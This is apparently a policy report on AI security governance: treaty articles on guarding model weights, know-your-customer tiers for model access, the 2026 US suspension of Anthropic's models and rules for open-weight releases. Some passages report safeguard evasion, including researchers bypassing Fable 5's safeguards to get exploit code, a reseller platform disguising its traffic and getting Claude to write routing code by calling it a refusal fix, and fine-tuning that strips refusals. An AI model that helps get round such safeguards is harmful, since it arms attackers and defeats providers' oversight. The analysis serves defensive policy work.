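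Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, but it doesn't define "adequate" or mention weights. The Code of Practice, which companies can use to show compliance, supplies most of the meaning. Signatories must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, which must include non-state outsiders and insiders. An appendix lists controls, such as a register of every place where weights are stored. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

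The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already available for download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a more capable one is free. It also means that the duty covers fewer existing models each time someone releases the weights of a model more capable than those already available.

California's law explicitly mentions weights and covers their "unauthorized modification or transfer", which includes sabotage as well as theft. It requires large developers to publish their approach to securing weights and then follow it. It sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by publishing a modest plan and carrying it out.

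The phrase "unreleased model weights" is ambiguous. It could mean any weights that have not been released, including those of a closed model that millions of people use through hosted access. It could also mean only the weights of unreleased models, in which case the duty would end on the day a model goes on sale, even though its weights are still secret and worth stealing. The first reading fits the purpose of the law much better, but a treaty should not leave the choice to a court. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) avoids the problem with the phrase "proprietary or unreleased", because the weights of a closed model remain proprietary after the model goes on sale.

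New York's 2025 text was the only one of the three statutes to mention sophisticated attackers. It required "reasonable" protections that "appropriately" reduced the risk, a standard about as loose as "adequate". The words "within the large developer's control" could also lead to disputes over copies that a cloud partner holds. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

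The laws differ more usefully on when a theft must be reported. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's 2025 text counted any theft that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and required a report within 72 hours. The amended law kept that deadline. For a treaty, it is clearly better to require a report before anyone is hurt, because other governments can prepare for an attack only if they already know about the theft.

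### A sample treaty article

A short article could combine the best parts of these texts:

1. This article covers the weights of any model that a Party's testing institute has found able to give substantial help with a mass-casualty attack or a large-scale cyberattack. It also covers untested models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and modified copies of any covered model. It ceases to apply when the developer lawfully publishes the weights.
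2. Each Party shall by law require every custodian in its territory to protect covered weights against organised criminals, terrorist organisations and insiders. Annex A lists the minimum controls. The Parties shall revise it every year.
3. Each custodian answers under national law for the copies it holds. Each Party answers to the other Parties for inspecting its custodians and enforcing the law.
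4. A custodian that suspects a theft shall inform its government within 72 hours. That government shall inform the other Parties without delay.

Paragraph 2 sets the goal in the treaty and leaves the controls to an annex, as a compromise between general principles and detailed rules. A principle such as "adequate" security adapts to new threats but lets a weak custodian claim that it complied, while a detailed rule is easy to check but soon out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators could write good specific rules on security with help from the national security community, which knows attackers that many companies have never faced. This is sound advice within one country but awkward between the United States and China, because each side's experts work alongside the people who break into the other side's networks.

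The annex could start from RAND's 262 controls. China may object to a list adapted from an American government catalogue, so the annex could also accept equivalent controls from the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. NIST has published comparisons between that standard and its own controls.

The first difficulty is applying the duty to start-ups. Suppose a company of twelve people has a licence to run a covered model on its own machines. It cannot staff a security team day and night, and two-person approval gives little protection when everybody shares an office and most of the passwords. California's law would exempt the company from the duty to publish a framework, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The sample article rightly has no such exemption, since a thief would prefer to target a small company with weak security. The company's realistic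 option is to leave the weights with a cloud host that meets the annex's requirements and use the model remotely. That is safer, but it makes start-ups more dependent on a few large companies. The article also covers a start-up that trains a small biological model if tests find the model dangerous. A threshold based on computing alone would miss such a model.

The sample article has a gap when a developer stores weights with a cloud host. The host is a custodian and answers for its copies, but if an intruder steals the developer's password and uses it to take the weights from the host's machines, each company can blame the other. The developer should therefore also answer for every copy it authorises, keep a register of those copies, and agree in writing with the host who is responsible for keys, buildings and staff. The article also needs to ban placing covered weights with a custodian outside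 the Parties' territory. Otherwise a developer could avoid the annex by renting servers in a country that has not joined the treaty.

As drafted, the duty covers military models, because a defence ministry that holds weights is a custodian. Most governments would demand an exemption. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, and the nuclear protection convention excludes military material. A complete exemption would be a mistake, because terrorists could misuse stolen weights regardless of who had held them. A better compromise is to keep the duty but drop foreign inspection for military models. Each government would certify its own military custodians and still report thefts, though it would be tempted to conceal the most embarrassing ones. The armed forces may already exceed SL3, because they have secure buildings and vetted staff.

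The article requires a developer to guard a model's weights closely even if it may lawfully publish them the next day. The duty still makes sense until publication, because a last test may persuade the developer to cancel the release, and cancelling only works if nobody has already taken the file. But the article also creates a bad incentive, since a developer that finds the annex too expensive to follow can avoid it by publishing. The word "lawfully" in paragraph 1 is meant to prevent this, but it has no effect unless another rule governs publication.

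### Checking compliance without a new leak

An inspector who could read the weights would be one more person able to steal them, but inspecting security does not require reading them. The inspector needs to see locks, logs, staff lists and software settings, and the weights can stay encrypted throughout.

These details are also sensitive, so the simplest course is to keep them from foreign governments. Auditors accredited in the custodian's own country would do the inspection, and the other Parties would receive only a certificate, its date and the version of the annex. But a government could accredit friendly auditors who certify everybody, and an auditor whom the custodian pays may be reluctant to fail it.

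Test attacks provide evidence that is harder to fake. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes elite outside teams that receive the system's design and code and try to break it, and SL4 adds deliberate attempts to take the weights out. To protect the real weights, the custodian can have the team try to steal a decoy, a file of random numbers of the same size behind the same defences. If the team gets the decoy out of the building, the defences have failed but no model has been lost. If the team fails, the evidence is weaker, because a better team or a bribed employee might have succeeded. Teams also have to come from outside the custodian and change from time to time.

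Peer review deals with the risk that a national authority is too lenient with the custodians it inspects. Following the method of the Financial Action Task Force, reviewers from other countries would examine the authority, not the laboratories. They would ask how many custodians it had inspected, how many had failed and what happened to them, and they could read sample reports with the technical details removed. A country where every custodian passes every year would have to explain why. Governments already have experience with domestic inspection systems. In another report, RAND draws lessons for AI developers from the regimes that enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors.

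Hardware could eventually replace some of this trust. A chip with a secret key built into it can sign a statement of which software it has loaded, a process called remote attestation. A remote inspector can check the signature to confirm that the machine is running only approved code, with its output cap and encryption on, without seeing the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want this for every chip that handles protected weights, but they warn that such features take years to develop and that developers must press manufacturers for them early. Rivals such as the United States and China would also have to trust signatures from each other's chips, even though either manufacturer might have built in a way to forge them. They could test randomly chosen chips, but this would reveal a good deal about each other's designs.

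Attestation covers only the machines that a custodian has declared, so these checks would all miss an undeclared copy of the weights on a disk in a drawer. The custodian's employees are the most likely to know of such a copy. An effective article would therefore give them a confidential way to report it to the national authority and protect them from dismissal if they do.

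## Know-your-customer rules for model access

Even a laboratory that secures its model weights perfectly can sell access to the model to a terrorist who opens an account. When a provider hosts a model, preventing misuse depends partly on whom it serves and how closely it monitors them. Banks have had legal duties to vet and monitor their customers for decades, under know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

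### From banks to model providers

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records and report large cash transactions. The Financial Action Task Force issued its first recommendations to governments in 1990. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress required banks to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. The know-your-customer routine that banks developed under these rules has five steps, each with a counterpart at a model provider.

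| Step | Bank | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Takes a name, birth date and address; asks who owns a company | Takes the same details; asks who will use the model through a company's software |
| Verify | Compares the details with a passport or company register | Does the same, perhaps with a live photograph |
| Assess the risk | Asks what the account is for; looks harder at cash businesses | Asks which capability the customer wants and why; looks harder at hacking and virology |
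| Watch the use | Looks for payments that do not fit the stated purpose | Looks for requests that do not fit it |
| Report | Tells the state's financial intelligence unit, without warning the customer | Tells an authority that national law would have to name |

Banks and model providers differ most in how they monitor their customers. A bank sees the amount, date and other party to a payment, but must guess its purpose. A model provider can read the customer's request, which is better evidence but much more intrusive. Checks before access also matter more than they do in banking, because a provider cannot take back an answer, while a bank can freeze money that is still in the account. Reporting a customer may help the police afterwards.

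Users are harder to identify when the customer is a business. A firm that builds a chemistry assistant on a hosted model may have 5,000 subscribers, but the provider deals only with the firm. Probably nobody will check the subscribers unless the contract requires the firm to do it.

### Customers who rent chips

Cloud companies that rent out chips can also check their customers. They know how many machines a customer rents and for how long, but usually not what the machines compute. Their checks, like the cloud checks in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, miss anyone who subscribes to a finished model.

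In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a duty of this second kind. American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the reporting requirement. The revocation did not affect the basis for the identity checks, an order Trump had signed in his first term. The department addressed remote customers again in November 2026, in its restrictions on access to advanced chips.

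### How many alarms are false

A provider could put every user through all five steps. The trouble with this is arithmetical. Suppose that a model has 1.2 billion users, of whom 120 intend serious harm, and that a check catches 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. All these figures are invented, and the check is better than any real one is likely to be. It produces

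120 × 0.99 ≈ 119 true alarms and

1,199,999,880 × 0.001 ≈ 1.2 million false ones.

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is correct. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 200,000 hours, a year's work for more than a hundred people.

Suppose the provider applies the same check only to 10,000 people who ask for a dangerous capability, and 10 of them are malicious (these numbers are also invented). The check catches about 10 and wrongly flags about 10. About half the alarms are correct, and one reviewer can get through them all in an afternoon.

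The check is equally accurate both times. What changes is the base rate, the share of malicious people among those whom the provider checks, which rises from one in 10 million to one in 1,000. With a base rate *p*, a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

*cp* ÷ (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is far smaller than *f*, nearly every alarm is false, however high the catch rate.

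Providers should therefore run intensive identity checks on people who apply for dangerous capabilities, not on everyone who uses the service. Malicious people have to apply to get those capabilities, and most of the public never will. But people who know that a check is coming can prepare for it, so it is uncertain how well the checks will work. If half of the 10 malicious applicants have documents good enough to pass, the provider misses five of them and still has 10 false alarms to deal with.

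A provider can also check ordinary users only after a sign of trouble, which raises the proportion of malicious users among those checked. Suppose a filter on requests flags 90 per cent of the 120 malicious users and one in 10,000 of the others, or 108 malicious people and 120,000 innocent ones. The same identity check then gives about 107 true alarms and 120 false ones. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which is optimistic, since a virologist whose vocabulary sets off the filter may also have an employer that worries the reviewer.

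Anthropic uses a version of this method. When its systems detect signs of, for example, unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, the company can require users to prove their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who fail to do so.

### Access in tiers

The leading companies now offer roughly three levels of access. Almost anyone can use a general model with standard safeguards, people who verify their identity can get fewer refusals, and vetted institutions can get the most dangerous capabilities.

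| Tier | Examples in 2026 | Who qualifies | What the provider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | OpenAI's standard models; Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | Most people in supported countries | Basic account details; at Anthropic, identity after signs of abuse |
| Verified identity | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations doing defensive security work | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, account security |
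| Vetted institution | OpenAI's Daybreak Red; Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Approved organisations | For Red, the organisation, its planned work and its access controls; for Mythos, Anthropic's own vetting |

OpenAI started its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. As OpenAI described it in November, the Blue tier reduces refusals on some general models for work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. The Red tier adds models that specialise in hacking, for customers who test defences by attacking them, though both tiers keep some safeguards on.

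An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that a thief would have to steal as well as the password. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet them.

Individuals cannot apply for Red, and organisations that apply may have to describe their security work and intended tasks. OpenAI can verify an enterprise as a whole, so its employees may never have to show OpenAI identity documents. The most advanced specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval and works only from an agreed list of internet addresses. Customers on either tier may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

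OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. This criterion measures usefulness and has little to do with danger, so it would favour a large security company over an unknown one that is just as harmless.

Anthropic's programme is more selective and less explicit about who qualifies. In June, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries could receive Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that since September, vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences have had its successor, Mythos 5.1, while the public gets Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the partners trusted and says that they use the model for defensive cybersecurity, but gives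 no criteria for becoming a partner.

Access to biological capabilities is also moving towards user verification. After its five biological cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, because filters cannot reliably detect an expert's intent. eWeek reports that the company planned to extend access gradually to verified academic and corporate researchers.

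Some developers of specialised biological tools also choose their users. Google DeepMind gives the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, to academics whose applications it approves. The terms chiefly restrict commercial use. Each approved applicant then holds a copy of the weights. Hosted access, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers, is therefore better for a dangerous tool.

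### Resellers and false identities

The people a provider checks may not be the people who use the model. For example, Anthropic traced the chikungunya grant application that its filters blocked in May 2026 to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not sell access. Many of them were virologists connected with civilian or military institutions. The platform sent their requests through American servers to disguise where they came from. It also used a service with zero data retention, which does not store the content of requests.

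The platform's developers got their own access through grey-market resellers and fake accounts. They knew their customers disliked Claude's refusals, so they built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other laboratories. The operator was back within days, and within weeks its developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. They got Claude to write much of this code by describing the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

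An identity check on new accounts would have examined the reseller or an invented person, not the scientists. One remedy is to require model providers to make resellers and cloud partners identify their users, much as a bank that handles payments for a foreign bank has to examine that bank's own controls. For the highest tier, a simpler rule is to ban resale, as OpenAI does for Daybreak. Zero data retention is also a poor fit for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can investigate requests that were not kept. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Fable, and Daybreak approval does not include zero retention.

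These rules would not have stopped the operator from buying new consumer subscriptions, because a false personal identity is easy to obtain. A false institution takes longer to set up because it needs a registration, an address, staff and a record of past work. Some people will still try to fake one. One customer presented himself to Claude as an American defence manufacturer, but Anthropic believes he was connected with a Chinese one. A provider that telephoned the American company would probably have discovered the deception.

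Someone who steals an API key avoids identity checks, because the key's owner has already passed them. An affiliate of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. A list of permitted internet addresses, like the one for GPT-6 Cyber, makes a stolen key useless unless the thief can work from inside the victim's network.

### Real names and unknown intentions

A customer can give a true name and still intend harm. The hijackers of September 2001 opened American bank accounts under their own names, and their transactions looked too ordinary to arouse suspicion. Vetting by an employer can also fail. The FBI concluded that a scientist with clearance at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters later that year. A clean record is also weak evidence that a customer is harmless. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone builders had been used only for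 ordinary freelance work.

Supporters of KYC can accept all this, because verification has other uses. It makes a ban harder to escape and helps a provider connect work that someone has spread across several accounts. It may also deter people who fear arrest, though not those who expect to die in the attack. If customers must state their purpose, the provider can compare it with their later requests. If a hospital says it wants help with vaccine design and then asks how to keep a virus stable in the air, the provider can at least ask why.

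Verification is worth more when an institution shares the responsibility. A university could name a supervisor for each project and show that its biosafety committee had approved the work. This would seriously hinder the wealthy sect with a front company, which would need a believable laboratory and colleagues willing to vouch for it. It would do little to stop a state laboratory whose government wants the dangerous research. Anthropic's first virology case, for example, involved work planned for a military institute, which would presumably have vouched for the work.

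### Privacy and exclusion

Know-your-customer rules give a company both a person's identity documents and a record of what that person asked. People ask chatbots about illness, debt, politics and their employers' secrets. A data theft could expose these records under real names, and a government could demand them, so journalists and dissidents would have good reason to avoid the service.

The concern is greater across borders. Anthropic writes that researchers sometimes inadvertently reveal secrets to its models, and that this knowledge can give governments an early view of dangerous research. This helps prevent attacks, but a foreign scientist or government could reasonably call it espionage.

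Tiered access partly addresses the privacy objection, because most people can keep using a general model without showing a passport. For higher tiers, a separate company could check applicants' identity documents and tell the provider only whether they are genuine. The law could also limit how long a provider keeps requests, and restrict reports to defined threats such as mass-casualty weapons. Under any design, someone still has to read suspicious conversations, but that intrusion is easier to justify for a few thousand applicants than for a billion users.

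Know-your-customer rules can also exclude legitimate researchers. A researcher in a poor country may lack a passport, a well-known employer or the money for a subscription and a security key. At its release, Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A provider in California may also reject a laboratory in Malawi simply because nobody on the provider's staff can assess it. Programmes that favour partners the company already knows will tend to leave such laboratories out.

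This is unfair and weakens the controls. Researchers with harmless projects who cannot get official access have a reason to use resellers, and their traffic makes more dangerous users harder to detect. Public funding for access, national bodies that can vouch for local institutions, and a right to a reasoned refusal would reduce the demand for resellers. These measures would cost money, and companies have little commercial reason to provide them.

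### The American suspension of June 2026

Governments can also decide who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national used either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

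The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. This claim comes from the company subject to the order, but Anthropic named the models it tested.

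Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence from a particular company if its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This second ground covers state intelligence services but not terrorists or criminals.

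The department's authority to do this is doubtful. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who uses a hosted model receives only the model's answers. Mayer Brown cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. It also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that authority.

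Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government could defend the order by arguing that access to a hosted model amounts to a release of the technology, because users can distil the model. The essay responds that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner ordinary software in machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. This is a good argument about the existing rules, but Congress could still write new ones.

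The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the department let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Such reporting is the last step of KYC, and the US government obtained it through a deal with one company.

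Customers lost a product that some had built their own software around. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a business might have to find every internal tool that sent requests to the models, because a foreign employee could be using the models through one of them. A customer with staff in Canada sued. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

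The order was a poor way to keep criminals from a model because nationality is a very weak indicator of intent. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American extortionist could have kept his account while a hospital's security team in Britain lost theirs. The list of 26 June was better because it approved named institutions together with their foreign staff.

The episode still matters for a treaty because a state treated hosted access as something it could control even when no weights left the company. Any government that agreed to regulate access would need clearer legal authority than that state had. Its partners would also want a promise that it would not cut off model access for their hospitals and power companies in one evening.

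### What a treaty would add

Companies can offer tiered access without a treaty, but each sets its own standard and can lower it to win customers. A treaty could set a common minimum standard for access to dangerous capabilities, which would leave malicious users with fewer lax providers. Its rules should depend on what a customer can get the system to do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a rule based only on the weights would either require institutional vetting for every Fable user or let the public use Mythos.

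The minimum requirements for the highest tier could include a verified institution, a named person responsible for the account, a ban on resale and a fixed period for keeping records. Providers would also have to report serious misuse to a national authority, and they could set stricter requirements of their own. Inspectors could test the system by applying under a false institutional identity and seeing how far the application got.

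A treaty could also let one state rely on another's vetting. At present, a Kenyan hospital that wants the restricted models of both OpenAI and Anthropic has to persuade two American companies that may know little about Kenyan hospitals. If a Kenyan authority could vet the hospital once for all member states, the hospital would save time and the providers would get better information. Banking rules similarly let a bank rely on another firm's identity check but hold the bank responsible for the result, which gives it a reason to choose that firm carefully.

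If member states recognize each other's vetting, one corrupt or careless authority could grant access to every provider's highest tier. States would therefore need to review each other's vetting and be able to suspend recognition. The United States and China would hardly trust each other to decide who should have the best hacking tools. Hospitals and public-health laboratories are a more promising place to begin, though the virology cases suggest there would be some suspicion there too.

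The last addition is shared notice of banned users, which Chan has proposed for Washington and Beijing. The reseller's quick return shows that a name is not enough, so a notice would also need document numbers, payment details and network addresses. Providers could exchange scrambled passport numbers to look for matches without reading each other's lists. Simple scrambling would give little protection, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer can quickly scramble them all to find the match. The system would need a secret key, held by a body that all the members trust.

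Shared notices also make mistakes more harmful. A wrongful ban by one company is a nuisance, but if the ban goes on a common list, it could shut a researcher out of every frontier model in the member states. A person should therefore review each case before a company sends a notice, and the notice should expire unless somebody renews it. The banned user also needs a way to appeal. Allowing appeals conflicts with the banking rule against warning a suspect, so the police might need the power to delay an appeal for a limited time while they investigate.

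## What open-weight releases leave for a treaty to regulate

A shared list of banned users has no effect on someone who downloads a model's published weights. They can run the model on their own machine without an account, so no provider checks their identity and nobody else sees their requests. A duty to guard the weights also becomes pointless once they are published. If 10,000 people copy a model on the day it is released, their copies will keep working no matter how well the developer secures its own.

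A little control remains over models as large as Kimi K3, because few groups own machines that can run them and most would have to use a cloud company's. But if one company turns a customer away, the customer can rent bare-metal servers from another or settle for a smaller model.

Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by AISI that existing defences against tampering were insufficient and that removing safeguards could take minutes. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which seemingly harmless fine-tuning did this and standard tests often missed the change.

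### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger from a published model depends on what it can do, and the best published models are several months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Scores contain some error, so an open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled sets of results. The gap would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's central score to be higher.

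| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, one Chinese model | 6 to 7 months |

The two models in AISI's study were both Chinese: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On short hacking tasks, they matched closed models released four and five months earlier. On the simulated 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, and V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the leading model. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release.

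These figures don't settle whether open models are rapidly catching up, as is often claimed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months to four. But in hacking, AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released in most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure for hacking comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

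The general gap is probably wider than four months. According to Epoch AI, open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and Epoch AI can rank only models with enough public results. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the gap, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

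### What government tests have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested its refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, and some answers may have been wrong.

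CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so its results show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. It points out that a person who runs the model on their own machines can bypass the refusals, however well those refusals withstand such prompts.

Kimi K3 was the next large release. Moonshot AI offered it as a hosted model from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes jointly released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average the model reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that gave full control, while the best models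 did so for about 20 of the flaws.

This evidence suggests Kimi K3 was well below the frontier, but UK AISI and CAISI still judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes had this result four days before the planned release, but neither had the power to make a Chinese company delay it.

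### Export law and the public domain

Existing export law mostly does not cover published material. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, exempts technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as such a restriction. Weights that anyone may download and share appear to qualify for the exemption, but those of AlphaFold 3 appear not to, because the academics approved to receive them may not share them.

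The Wassenaar Arrangement's exemption for published material protects scientific publishing. It makes sense for files already on the internet, because requiring a licence to export them would achieve nothing. It is odd when applied to the act of publishing, because a developer would need a licence to send controlled weights to one foreign company but not to release them to everybody. China is also outside the arrangement, so the arrangement's control lists do not bind Moonshot AI or Z.ai.

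The United States applied the same principle in January 2025, when the Commerce Department created an export control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Published weights were exempt, and lawyers understood the rule to also exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

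A government that exempts everything weaker than the best open model has a threshold that rises with each release. Epoch AI's scores show how this might have worked in 2026, if a regulator had used them to apply the exemption:

| Open-weight release | Score | Closed models that would have become exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, January | 148.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3, Grok 4 |
| GLM-5.1, April | 149.9 | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 |
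| Kimi K2.6, April | 151.6 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash |

Claude Opus 4.5 would have lost its protection by 0.05 points on an index with margins of error of several points. A threshold based on training compute would have worked no better. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a ninetieth of what xAI used for Grok 4, yet the two models scored about the same.

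The rising threshold, which the EU's Code of Practice also uses, is sensible up to a point, but a general score can hide important differences. If a closed model were ordinary at mathematics and programming but unusually good at virology, an open model with a higher average score would free the closed model's custodian from a duty that was still useful. Models should therefore be compared on their abilities in the same dangerous field. Even then, a company in one country can end the duties of custodians in every other country by publishing a model's weights, so a treaty that doesn't regulate publication lets the least cautious developer undo its other rules.

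### A rule about the decision to publish

Publication is a deliberate act by a developer that usually has a name, an office and a government. A treaty can regulate it up to the moment when the file goes online. The sample article on custody needs such a rule anyway, because it releases a developer from its duties when it "lawfully" publishes. A companion article might read:

1. Each Party shall forbid developers and custodians in its territory to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, or of a specialised biological model, until its testing institute has examined the model.
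2. The institute shall test the model with its refusals removed, and again after a skilled team has fine-tuned it for harmful tasks.
3. The Party shall forbid publication if the model gives substantial help with a mass-casualty attack or a large-scale cyberattack.
4. Before any permitted publication, the developer shall give vetted defenders access to the model for at least 60 days.

The custody article covers untested models only above 10²⁶ operations. That limit would be useless here, since Kimi K2.5 falls far below it.

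An evaluator can fairly take a closed model's filters and monitoring into account, but has to judge an open model without them and without its refusals. A common standard therefore affects their developers unequally. If a model proves dangerous, the developer of a closed one can still sell access behind strong safeguards, while a developer planning an open release may have to keep the weights private.

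GLM-5.3 shows why it is hard to decide which models the rule should cover. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. Z.ai reports that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected and that its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. If the article exempted modified versions of models that had already passed, it would exempt GLM-5.3. If it covered all modified versions, the institutes would have more models than they could test, because by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others.

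European guidelines deal with this by placing duties only on people who make significant modifications. Gomes objects that removing safeguards takes so little computing that it falls below any such threshold. This is a serious gap in a rule that relies on refusals, but less serious in the sample article, because the institute already assumes that the refusals will be removed. The article needs to cover later training that adds dangerous ability. A limit on the computing used for modification would cover the larger efforts, and the fine-tuning test in paragraph 2 gives some idea of what the smaller ones could achieve.

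Paragraph 3 does not say whether the help a model gives should be measured relative to what published models already offer. If it is, and each release may exceed the best published model by two points, five releases could raise the level by ten without breaking the rule. A fixed limit would prevent this, but once a country outside the treaty published a model above the limit, members would still be unable to publish equivalent models, even though these would add no danger. A fixed limit is probably safer, provided that the Parties can jointly suspend it once an equivalent model is freely available.

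Governments have so far left most decisions about open-weight releases to companies. Without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, as Özcan and colleagues write. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

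Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 came closest to the sample article. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, Z.ai evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners, and it then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

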